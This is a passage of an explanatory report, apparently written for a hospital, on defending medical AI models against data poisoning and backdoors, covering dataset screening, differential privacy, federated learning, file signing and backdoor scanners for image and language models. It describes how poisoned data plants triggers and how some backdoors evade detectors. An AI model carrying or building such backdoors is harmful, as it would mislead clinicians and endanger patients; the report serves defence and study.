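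In two of the five runs on 50,000 unpoisoned photographs, clustering wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. It flagged none in the other three. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so a team should train several temporary networks and give priority to images that clustering flags repeatedly.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, had less favourable results. It reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 16 defences on general images. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after spectral filtering ranged from 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 95% with 20% poisoned. These figures probably overstate the problem for a hospital, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If each attack had a single target label, poisoning 1% of the data would make half of that class poison. The researchers also used default settings,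 which they acknowledge may have made some defences less effective.

A hospital should test a detector on its own images because performance can vary widely between datasets. In the same comparison, a pre-training method called Metasift was the only one to combine near-zero attack success with good accuracy, roughly 66% to 80%, on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to about 13% even when the data wasn't poisoned. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss how a defence affects clean data.

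Poison that closely resembles clean data is the hardest to find. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade their method in 2018, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the method separates poisoned from clean data poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poison that looked like the target class and was labeled as that class. The researchers limited the search to the class containing the 100 poison samples and let the detector flag 135 images. It found none of the poison in most tests and about half in one.

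### Why most flags are false

As in membership tests, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose Eastmere's million X-rays contain 250 poison samples, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of flagged images is

0.95 × 250 + 0.01 × 999,750 = 237.5 + 9,997.5 = 10,235

Only about 2.3% of them are poison. A radiologist who spent one minute on each would need about 170 hours.

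That review is itself a second check, if the radiologist reads each image without seeing the stored label and the team keeps only the images where the two disagree. Suppose this check also catches 95% of the poison and wrongly keeps 1% of the clean images. How much it helps depends on whether the two checks make their mistakes independently:

| | Detector alone | Both checks, independent mistakes | Both checks, half of the false flags repeated |
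|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 10,235 | 326 | 5,224 |
| Share that are poison | 2.3% | 69% | 4.3% |
| Poison samples missed | About 12 | About 24 | About 24 |

The last column may be more realistic. A detector tends to flag images that look unlike others with the same label, including ordinary labelling mistakes, and the radiologist would disagree with those labels too. Correcting thousands of wrong labels would improve the model, but the team would still not know which ones an attacker had changed.

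Combining two detectors that use the same activations may not help either. In the X-ray run with 5% poison, clustering alone found all the poisoned images with no false alarms. Counting an image as poisoned only if the spectral score also flagged it reduced the share found to 61.7%.

Records of who filed each image are a more independent check. Suppose one technician filed 1,000 of the million X-rays, including all 250 poison samples. About 237 of the poison samples would be flagged, along with about 8 of the other 750 by mistake, so the technician would have about 245 flagged images. A colleague who filed 1,000 clean images would have about 10. Counting flags per person would help identify the source before anyone re-read an image. This would work less well if the attacker had used many accounts.

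A team could also remove every flagged image without reviewing it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing the most suspicious 10% of a large set of captioned images barely affected performance on clean data. Eastmere would lose only 1% of its X-rays. But if a rare disease had 500 images and the detector flagged 300 of them, the model might not learn to recognise the disease. The team should count the flags for each diagnosis before removing anything, and keep the removed files in case it needs to investigate who added them.

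## Limiting what any one record can do during training

Screening a dataset can miss poison samples, and genuine records can leak from a model that nobody attacked. Differential privacy addresses leakage during training by limiting how much the finished model can depend on any one record. The limit holds no matter who supplied the other records, so a hospital benefits from it even if it doesn't recognise an attack.

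Suppose Eastmere trains its classifier on dataset D, which contains a certain X-ray, and again on D′, which is the same except that the X-ray is missing. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, review 74 studies and give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record and every set of possible results O,

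Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, often about one divided by the number of records.

### Clipping, noise and a running total

For each record, ordinary training calculates a gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that the record calls for. The usual private version, DP-SGD, handles the gradients differently:

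1. It clips them. If a record's gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients in a batch, adds random noise in proportion to C, and only then changes the parameters.
3. It keeps a running total. Every step could reveal a little more about the records, so a program called a privacy accountant works out the total ε for the whole run.

Suppose C is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and Eastmere trains in batches of 1,000 X-rays. If an oddly labelled X-ray has a gradient of length 20, the gradient is scaled down to length 1, so it can change the batch's total by no more than one standard deviation of the noise. But if the gradients of all 1,000 X-rays point the same way, together they can change the total by 1,000. The model can therefore learn what many X-rays have in common, but very little that is unique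 to one.

### What epsilon means for a membership test

The definition applies to anything an attacker does with the finished model, including a membership test. Let O be all the models for which the test answers "this record was in the training data". The probability of that answer is the test's true-positive rate if the record was there and its false-positive rate if it wasn't. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

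At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an ε of 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. An ε of 8 allows 2,981 × 0.1%, or 298%, which is not a useful bound because no rate can exceed 100%. The bound reaches 100% at an ε of about 6.9.

Ignoring δ makes little difference here. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, uses a δ of 0.000006, which would add 0.0006 percentage points. It also says that medical imaging studies commonly treat ε below 10 as private. A model can therefore be called "differentially private" without any useful bound on how well a careful membership test can succeed.

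An attack may fail even without a bound, but a hospital that downloads its starting model has more reason to want a small ε, given Feng and Tramèr's results on tampered models.

### Why the protected unit must be the patient

DP-SGD normally clips each image or note separately, so its ε covers one image or one note. If a patient has five scans in the training data and ε is 1 per scan, removing one scan can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e, and removing all five can change it by a factor of up to e⁵. The patient's ε is therefore 5, and the bound on the membership test rises from 0.27% to 148 × 0.1%, or about 15%. With seven scans, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer offers any protection.

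Medical datasets commonly contain several images per patient. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used 193,361 chest X-rays of 54,176 patients, about 3.6 per patient, from a German hospital, mostly from intensive care. They acknowledge that their guarantees cover only single X-rays. A patient with four X-rays and an ε of 1 for each would have a bound of about 5.5%, and the sickest patients would have the weakest protection because they have the most X-rays.

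*P3SGD* (2019), a study of tissue images, instead defines D and D′ as datasets that differ by all the images of one patient. For this patient-level guarantee, the training program has to sample and clip each patient's images together, so that five scans have no more influence than one. It therefore needs to know which images belong to the same person. One of the five datasets in the chest X-ray study has no patient identifiers, so this method can't be used on it. When Eastmere removes names from its records, it should replace them with a code that still links each patient's files.

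A value of ε is therefore not enough to support a supplier's privacy claim. NIST notes that the field lacks standards, and it published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organizations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could re-identify a person in the data. A hospital should ask what ε and δ are, how the supplier calculated them, whether they apply to a patient or a file, and whether they cover the whole training run. In the chest X-ray study, the best model from the strongest starting point had used, on average, only two thirds of an ε budget of 1. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that the full run's ε still applies, because they chose the model after training had ended.

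### The cost in accuracy

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of chest X-rays to recognise four conditions, including pneumonia, and X-rays with no finding. They compared several starting models at four privacy settings. The table averages the AUC over the five collections for two of those starting points. The second column is the bound worked out above, for a patient with a single X-ray:

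| ε per X-ray, at most | Highest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | AUC, pretrained on chest X-rays | AUC, pretrained on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.821 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.826 | 0.701 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.828 | 0.720 |
| 9 | No useful bound | 0.830 | 0.726 |
| No privacy | No bound | 0.871 | 0.846 |

With a model pretrained on X-rays, most of the drop in AUC comes from using differential privacy at all. Going from no privacy to an ε of 9 lowers the AUC by 0.041, and going from 9 to 1 lowers it by only another 0.009, so a hospital with such a model has little reason to choose the looser setting. With a model pretrained on photographs, the strict setting lowers the AUC far more, especially when there is little training data. On the smallest collection, of 12,000 training X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.594.

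The good results depend partly on the starting model's pretraining, which used 153,255 other X-rays with the same five labels. In some private runs, the best version came after a single pass over the new data. A hospital that wants to detect something the starting model wasn't trained on could lose more performance. The patients in those 153,255 X-rays also got no protection, because the pretraining wasn't private. Making it private as well, with an ε of 7.93, lowered the AUC by about another 0.05. That ε is also too large to give a useful bound at 0.1% false positives.

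Training fewer parameters helped, because DP-SGD adds noise to each one it trains. With LoRA, the strict privacy setting lowered the AUC about half as much as it did without LoRA on the two collections tested. The AUC on the smallest collection was 0.925, compared with 0.943 without differential privacy.

These losses are for images. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues also covers health records and other kinds of data. It reports severe losses under strict privacy for some of them, particularly complex or underrepresented ones.

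### Smaller groups of patients

Differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for some patients than for others. The record of a patient unlike the rest tends to produce a large gradient, which clipping shrinks, and there may be too few similar patients to outweigh the noise. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) cites work from 2019 that found larger losses for underrepresented groups. Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often the most exposed to membership inference, so the patients who most need the protection may also lose the most accuracy.

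The losses were smaller for chest X-rays. With X-ray pretraining, an ε of 1 lowered the average AUC by 0.051 and the AUC of the worst-served group by 0.059. The gap between the best and worst age groups widened from 0.039 to 0.044. Patients aged 70 or over usually had the lowest scores. The datasets had no usable records of race or ethnicity, so the study compared only age and sex, and losses could be larger in other groups. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most medical studies don't measure these differences.

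A small gap between groups can also mean that a model does badly for all of them. At an ε of 1, models that started from random parameters had the smallest gap between age groups because they did little better than guessing for everyone. Eastmere should therefore look at the score of its worst-served group as well as the size of the gap. It should also check rare diagnoses separately.

### Leakage from poisoned data

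The guarantee also holds when someone has poisoned the data, as Tramèr and colleagues note. In the earlier example, a clinic employee adds eight mislabelled copies of a colleague's X-ray to find out whether Eastmere supplied the original. The eight copies are in both D and D′, which differ only in Eastmere's record. With an ε of 1, the employee could therefore detect that record at most 0.27% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however many copies they added. In the experiment on photographs, eight copies gave a detection rate of 59% without this protection.

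Tramèr and colleagues capped each example's loss, which is simpler and faster than DP-SGD. They didn't test DP-SGD against their attack. The cap limits how strongly a correctly labelled record can counteract the mislabelled copies during training, which is the effect the attack detects. With a cap of 1, adding one mislabelled copy still helped the attacker slightly, but adding more made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. Ordinary membership inference, without poisoning, worked almost as well as it did before the cap.

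Capping the loss at 0.001 reduced ordinary membership inference nearly to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still make the attack up to three times as successful. Loss clipping also adds no noise and provides no formal privacy guarantee (ε), so a hospital could rely only on the test results. The dishonest-partner attack, in which half of the training data is mislabelled, still worked under moderate clipping.

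DP-SGD blocked direct extraction in the loss landscape attack. Al Mamun and colleagues base their claim that some leakage remains on one secret in one small language model, GPT-2 Small, using the version of the attack that alters the training procedure:

| ε | Where the true number ranked among the candidates |
|---|---|
| 10 | Top 100 |
| 100 | Top 100 |
| 500 | Top 50 |
| Infinite, with very little noise | Top 5 |
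| Infinite, with almost no noise | First |

An infinite ε provides no privacy guarantee, so there was none to bypass. At an ε of 10, the true number scored below the average of the other candidates. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the candidates would have ranked above it, so its place in the top 100 is very weak evidence of a leak.

An ε of 10 can still be useful for a secret like this. Without the record, an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit number. Training on the record can multiply that chance by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to about 0.002%, ignoring δ. But if the same number appears in two notes, the factor is e²⁰ and the limit rises to about 49%. With three notes, the guarantee sets no limit. Clinical notes repeat a lot of text, so the training program would have to clip the combined contribution of each patient's notes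 for the guarantee to offer much protection.

Al Mamun and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that strong privacy can ruin a language model. In their unpoisoned runs, the model gave the correct next token an average probability of about 51% with almost no noise and 0.8% at an ε of 10 (geometric averages calculated from the reported loss). A developer who needed a usable model might reduce the noise until the privacy guarantee disappeared. However, this was a small model trained on general text, and the X-ray results show how much the starting model can matter.

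The guarantee also assumes that the program actually clips and adds noise. An attacker who controls the training code could leave out either step.

### Why a backdoor can survive

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but someone who plants a backdoor usually adds many. Suppose a model trained without poison labels an image of a collapsed lung containing the trigger "normal" 10% of the time. With an ε of 1 per image, one poisoned image could raise this to at most 27%, and two to at most 74%. With three, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out a backdoor that always works.

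A group of 250 poison samples could still have an effect. One pass over Eastmere's million X-rays takes 1,000 batches. If each batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in any one direction builds up to about √1,000, or 32. A single X-ray can contribute at most 1, which the noise hides. But 250 poison samples that all link the same mark to the label "normal" could contribute up to 250. Adding enough noise to hide them would also hide a real disease that appears in only 250 X-rays.

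A hospital group can limit backdoors more directly by making each hospital, rather than each sample, the protected unit, a distinction drawn in *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (2023). All of one hospital's poisoned samples then count as a single contribution, however many there are. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that this restrains backdoors but also reduces performance. The loss is likely to be large when ten hospitals train together, because the noise has to hide everything that any one of them contributes, including what the model could learn from its unusual patients.

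### Hiding each hospital's update or inspecting it

In federated learning, protecting patients' privacy can make poisoning harder to detect. Suppose nine honest hospitals each change a parameter by 1 and a dishonest one changes it by 11. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum, 20. It would receive the same sum if all ten hospitals had changed the parameter by 2, so it can't detect the dishonest change.

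Many defences require the server to inspect each update separately. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes how Krum keeps the updates closest to the rest and FLAME filters updates by clustering them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduced AlignIns, which also examines each update separately and worked best against loss landscape poisoning. But a server that can inspect an update can also try to extract patient records from it, as in the attack by Shi and colleagues.

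Even without secure aggregation, the server may not catch an attacker. *When Does Trust Help?* reports that Krum and similar defences failed to stop strong targeted backdoors in tests on software that detects network intrusions.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) is one of several proposals to combine private updates with protection against dishonest participants. In principle, the hospitals could run the comparison inside a cryptographic calculation that reveals only which updates to reject. The same calculation could check that every update is below an agreed size, since a dishonest hospital could otherwise skip the clipping unnoticed. This takes more computation than a plain sum, and the choice of which updates to reject can be no better than the comparison it is based on.

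The server could also add up the updates in small groups and compare the totals. If the ten hospitals were paired, the dishonest hospital's pair would total 12 and the other four pairs would each total 2. The server could spot and reject the unusual total, but this would also discard an honest hospital's work, and each update would be hidden in a total of two updates instead of ten.

Alternatively, each hospital could run DP-SGD on its own patients before sending anything, as in the local methods that Mohammadi and colleagues describe. The server could then inspect every update, and the guarantee would still limit what the server could learn about a patient. But if ten hospitals each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 1 if the server added it once. The extra noise lowers accuracy and makes a manipulated update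 harder to detect. Each hospital would also have to run training code that it had checked itself.

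## Testing a finished model for backdoors and altered files

Data screening and private training help only a hospital that can see the training data or control the training, so a hospital that downloads a finished model has to test the model itself. Cryptographic checks can establish whether anyone changed the file after the supplier released it. Establishing whether the model learned a backdoor before release is much harder, and the available detectors work best on the kinds of backdoor their developers had in mind.

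### Has anyone changed the file?

Hashes protect a model file just as they protect training images, if the supplier publishes the hash of the file it released. But if the hash and the file come from the same web page, an intruder who replaced one could have replaced both.

A digital signature closes this gap. The supplier uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. Eastmere still has to get the public key from a source it trusts and check who owns it, because an impostor could publish a model under a name one letter different from a well-known developer's and sign it with their own key.

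The signature should cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the settings, any adapters, the table used to split text into tokens and the code that defines the network's layers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe "architecture backdoors", which an attacker hides in that code rather than in the parameters. Eastmere should also hash and sign its own approved copy, then check it each time the model starts. A version compressed to run on cheaper hardware needs its own hash and tests.

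Some model files are dangerous just to open. Many older ones use pickle, a file format from the Python programming language that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Opening a pickle file can run any instruction in it, so a malicious file could copy patient records before anyone has tested the model. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news article about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that could run malicious code. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and their labels. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, Eastmere can open it on an isolated computer with no patient data, then save the parameters in a safer format.

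A valid signature identifies who released the file and shows that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the training was clean, and neither does a safe file format. If a supplier unknowingly trained on 250 poison samples, its signature on the backdoored model would still be valid.

| What happened | Do hashes and signatures reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the file on the download site | Yes, if Eastmere has the supplier's real public key |
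| Someone altered Eastmere's approved copy | Yes |
| An impostor published a tampered model | Only if staff check whose key signed it |
| The supplier signed a file that runs harmful code | No |
| The supplier trained the model on poisoned data | No |

### Reconstructing a trigger

One way to look for a learned backdoor is to try to reconstruct its trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains the idea as a search for a "shortcut". For example, a small mark is enough to make a backdoored model classify every X-ray as normal, while a clean model should require a large change.

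The tester needs the model's parameters and some clean images, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the attacker's target label:

1. Pick a label t.
2. Search for a single mark that makes the model give label t to almost every image, and keep the mark as small as possible.
3. Repeat the search for every other label.
4. Check whether one label needs a much smaller mark than the rest.

The mark has two parts. A mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave the image alone) to 1 (replace it completely), and a pattern Δ gives the replacement values. The marked image is

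x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search adjusts m and Δ, but not the model, to reduce

[sum over the clean images of L(F_θ(x′), t)] + λ × [sum of all the values in m]

The first part of this total is small when the model gives the label t, and the second is small when the mark is small. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a classifier has five labels, and the smallest marks have sizes of 100, 96, 104, 98 and 20. Neural Cleanse compares them with the median, which one extreme value can't distort. The median is 98. The sizes lie 2, 2, 6, 0 and 78 away from it, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2. *BELT* (2023) gives the formula for the outlier score:

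score = |smallest size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD) = 78 / (1.4826 × 2) = 26.3

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into the standard deviation of a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a model with a score above 2. This model's score is far higher, so the fifth label is probably the attacker's target.

A score above 2 can't establish that a model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, although *BELT* describes such models that way. If mark sizes were independent and followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, so a clean classifier with 16 labels would have about a 31% chance of at least one mark that small. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

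### Why the outlier score fails with two labels

Many diagnostic models have only two labels, such as "pneumonia" and "normal". Suppose the smallest marks for these have sizes of 20 and 100. The median is 60, both sizes lie 40 away from it, and the MAD is therefore 40:

score = 40 / (1.4826 × 40) = 0.67

Any two different sizes give the same score. If the sizes are a and b, with a smaller than b, the median is halfway between them. The MAD and the distance from a to the median both equal (b − a)/2, so they cancel and leave a score of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Even sizes of 1 and 1,000 give this score, so the test can never flag a two-label model. A supplier's report that its pneumonia detector "passed Neural Cleanse" on this score is therefore no evidence that the detector is free of backdoors.

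Three labels are enough to produce a flag, but the score then depends heavily on chance. Sizes of 90, 98 and 100 give a score of 2.7 because 98 and 100 happen to be close together, even though 90 is hardly a suspicious size.

The reconstructed marks can still be useful if the tester compares models instead of labels. Suppose Eastmere trains ten models of the same design on data it trusts, and it takes a mark of between 90 and 110 to make each one classify collapsed lungs as "normal". A downloaded model that can be fooled with a mark of only 20 is suspicious, regardless of how many labels it has. Comparing the same label across models also accounts for some diagnoses being naturally easier to fake than others.

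A small mark that changes a model's output can be a normal feature of the class rather than a backdoor trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse could reconstruct a mark that almost always made the model choose a label nobody had poisoned. The mark looked like an aeroplane, so it was reasonable for the model to classify images containing it as aeroplanes. On X-rays, Neural Cleanse might similarly produce a realistic lung nodule. A radiologist should therefore check whether the mark looks like the finding the model reports or like something unrelated, such as a white square.

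*Pick your Poison* proposes repairing the model, then testing the mark on both the original and repaired versions. A trigger should work only on the original, while a picture of an aeroplane should work on both. This comparison might also suit two-label models because it doesn't depend on the number of labels, but it is reliable only if the repair removed the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small and works on every image, so it could easily miss a faint pattern spread across a whole scan or a backdoor that affects only some patients.

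### What TrojAI found

The largest tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models for a series of competitions. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Trigger inversion is the general name for reconstructing triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. Weight analysis doesn't run the model at all. It calculates statistics from the parameters in each layer, such as their average and spread, and a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models then judges whether the statistics look suspicious. Reese and colleagues report these AUCs. The weight-analysis results come from one team, and the trigger-inversion results from three:

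| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Not reported in this comparison | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text classification and similar tasks | 0.95 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Agents that learn from rewards | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network security | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | Not reported in this comparison | 1.00 |

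A detector with an AUC of 0.92, typical of the better image detectors, can still miss many backdoored models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 63% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. If it could wrongly flag only 1% of clean models, it would catch about 37% of backdoored ones.

A detector's stated confidence can also mislead. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, which is 0.69 for a detector that always gives a 50% chance of a backdoor and rises steeply when a detector is confidently wrong. One image detector had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, which is far worse than always answering 50%. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat "99% likely to be clean" as a real probability unless someone has checked how often such predictions are right.

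The competition gave the teams labelled example models, which hospitals rarely have. One image-classification set contained 288 networks, half of them backdoored. Eastmere could train a similar set for a small X-ray classifier, but doing so for a large language model would be very expensive. A detector trained on Eastmere's set might also learn to recognise only the backdoors Eastmere had planted. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round, and that detectors built for images often failed on text.

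Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network with an easy task has many spare parameters that can conceal a backdoor. This is a concern for medicine, where developers often fine-tune a large pretrained model to choose between two diagnoses. Trigger inversion worked better than weight analysis on large models but took much more computation. For object detection, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while a new one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

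Most of the competition's backdoors worked very reliably, which may have made them easier to find. The testers therefore tried the detectors on models whose backdoors worked less often. For question-answering models, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, they tested the four best detectors on a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors. All four had a perfect AUC in the main competition, but some did much worse on this set, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result matters because a backdoor that hides a tumour half the time would still be very dangerous.

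False alarms occurred because clean models sometimes learned accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that behaved much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The problem is familiar in hospitals, where an X-ray model might learn to treat a portable scanner's label as a sign of a sicker patient. Flagging this model as attacked would be a mistake, but the flag would still point to a serious fault, so Eastmere should investigate flags even when it has no reason to suspect anyone.

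None of the competition rounds listed in the final report involved a medical task. The programme also didn't cover language models with more than about 7 billion parameters, which leaves out many that hospitals could now download.

### Scanners for language models

A scanner can test each of a classifier's labels as the attacker's target, but a language model has too many possible outputs to test this way. BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the model learns strong links between that sentence's words. Given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT adds each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the same continuation keeps appearing with high probability.

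BAIT's developers tested it on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Three of the models were closed ones from OpenAI, so the method can work without access to a model's parameters. But the attacks used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as outputs. The same report warns that an attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which helps explain why it calls language models "a security crisis" despite giving a perfect AUC for them.

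Microsoft's researchers took another approach, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail. They use the tendency of language models to memorize training data, which is normally a privacy problem, to recover the poison samples. The scanner needs the model's files, but no example of the trigger or the bad behaviour:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
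2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that keep recurring, since the trigger appears in many poison samples.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and scores how strongly the model reacts.

The score combines three signals. The first comes from attention, the weights that determine how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a new one. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens give little attention to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another. The second signal is lower entropy, which means the trigger makes the output more predictable. The third is a large difference between the output with the trigger and the output without it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls such signals "signatures" of a backdoored model.

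The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested (270 million parameters), a single token from a multi-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88%) and none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure computer code, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models. Thirteen clean models are a small sample, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

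The scanner's main limitation is that it looks only for fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples during fine-tuning. If an attacker edited the parameters directly, the model might have no poisoned examples to reproduce.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that a backdoored model will reveal its trigger. The backdoor was triggered by a topic, obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter, instead of a set phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. A search for recurring strings would find nothing in such a sample. The result shows why a trigger based on meaning is much harder to find, although the test did not use Microsoft's full scanner,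 which uses many more generation settings.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tested methods for reconstructing triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activity. They worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. A medical equivalent of such a trigger might be any elderly patient with diabetes, however the doctor words the note.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that compares detection methods across several kinds of attack, found that some could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor tended to find jailbreaks instead, prompts that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. A tester who finds a prompt that makes a medical model give dangerous advice should therefore try it on a trusted model of the same kind. If both models give the advice,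 the prompt isn't evidence of a backdoor.

Scanning clinical language models raises two further problems that these tests didn't examine. The most common strings in the scanner's outputs might be template text, so the scanner could miss a trigger that appears in only 250 notes. The outputs might also contain real patient records, because the method extracts training data. Eastmere should run the scan inside its own protected systems and treat the results as patient data.

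An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design a backdoor to evade it. *BELT* showed that even old types of backdoor can get past recent defences with some changes, and the benchmark includes a backdoor built to avoid detection. Finding a working trigger is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result rules out only the backdoors the scan could detect.

### Can a heatmap show the trigger?

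Medical software often comes with heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image behind a diagnosis. If a model reacts to a trigger, the heatmap might show it. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* on brain MRI scans and photographs of skin lesions, with triggers in 10% of the training data.

They used three triggers. One slightly brightened the black background of a brain scan, by too little for a person to notice. Another slightly warped the whole scan. The last was a pen mark on the skin, of the kind doctors really leave beside a lesion. The brain-scan triggers made healthy scans look like tumours, and the pen marks made benign lesions look malignant. The researchers then applied three heatmap methods to the backdoored networks:

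| Trigger | Attack success rate | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter background, brain MRI | 100% | Saliency showed the background; Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient missed it |
| Warped image, brain MRI | 96% | No clear separation between the trigger and normal features |
| Pen mark, skin photograph | 96% | All three methods showed the pen mark |

Part of the difference probably comes from how the methods work. A saliency map measures how much the model's answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a slightly brightened black pixel might have a value of 0.004 and a bright pixel 0.8. If the model is equally sensitive to both, the bright pixel gets 200 times the weight, so the dark background nearly disappears from the map.

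The images from Nikulins and colleagues suggest that heatmaps reveal the pen marks better than the background trigger, although the researchers conclude the opposite. All three heatmap methods found the pen marks, but two missed the background. The researchers also checked the heatmaps by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the model's output changed. In skin photographs, they replaced those pixels with white, but the model classified an all-white image as malignant with 100% confidence. The test therefore can't cleanly show whether removing the pen mark removed the false diagnosis.

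The more basic problem for a hospital is that a heatmap explains only one image at a time. The researchers knew the triggers and could produce triggered images to examine, but Eastmere would have only ordinary images, on which a backdoor is inactive. One result suggests that ordinary images might sometimes be enough, though Nikulins and colleagues describe no clean model for comparison. On a tumour scan without the trigger, the saliency map still highlighted part of the background, which they take as a sign that the model was checking for its trigger. Clean networks may also respond to the background, for instance to find the edge of the skull.

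Eastmere could produce saliency maps for several hundred ordinary scans with both the suspect model and a trusted one, and measure how much of each map falls outside the patient's body. A large difference between the two models would justify a closer look. Saliency maps are probably most useful after someone has noticed a strange diagnosis, when there is a particular image to explain.

### Backdoors that return patient records

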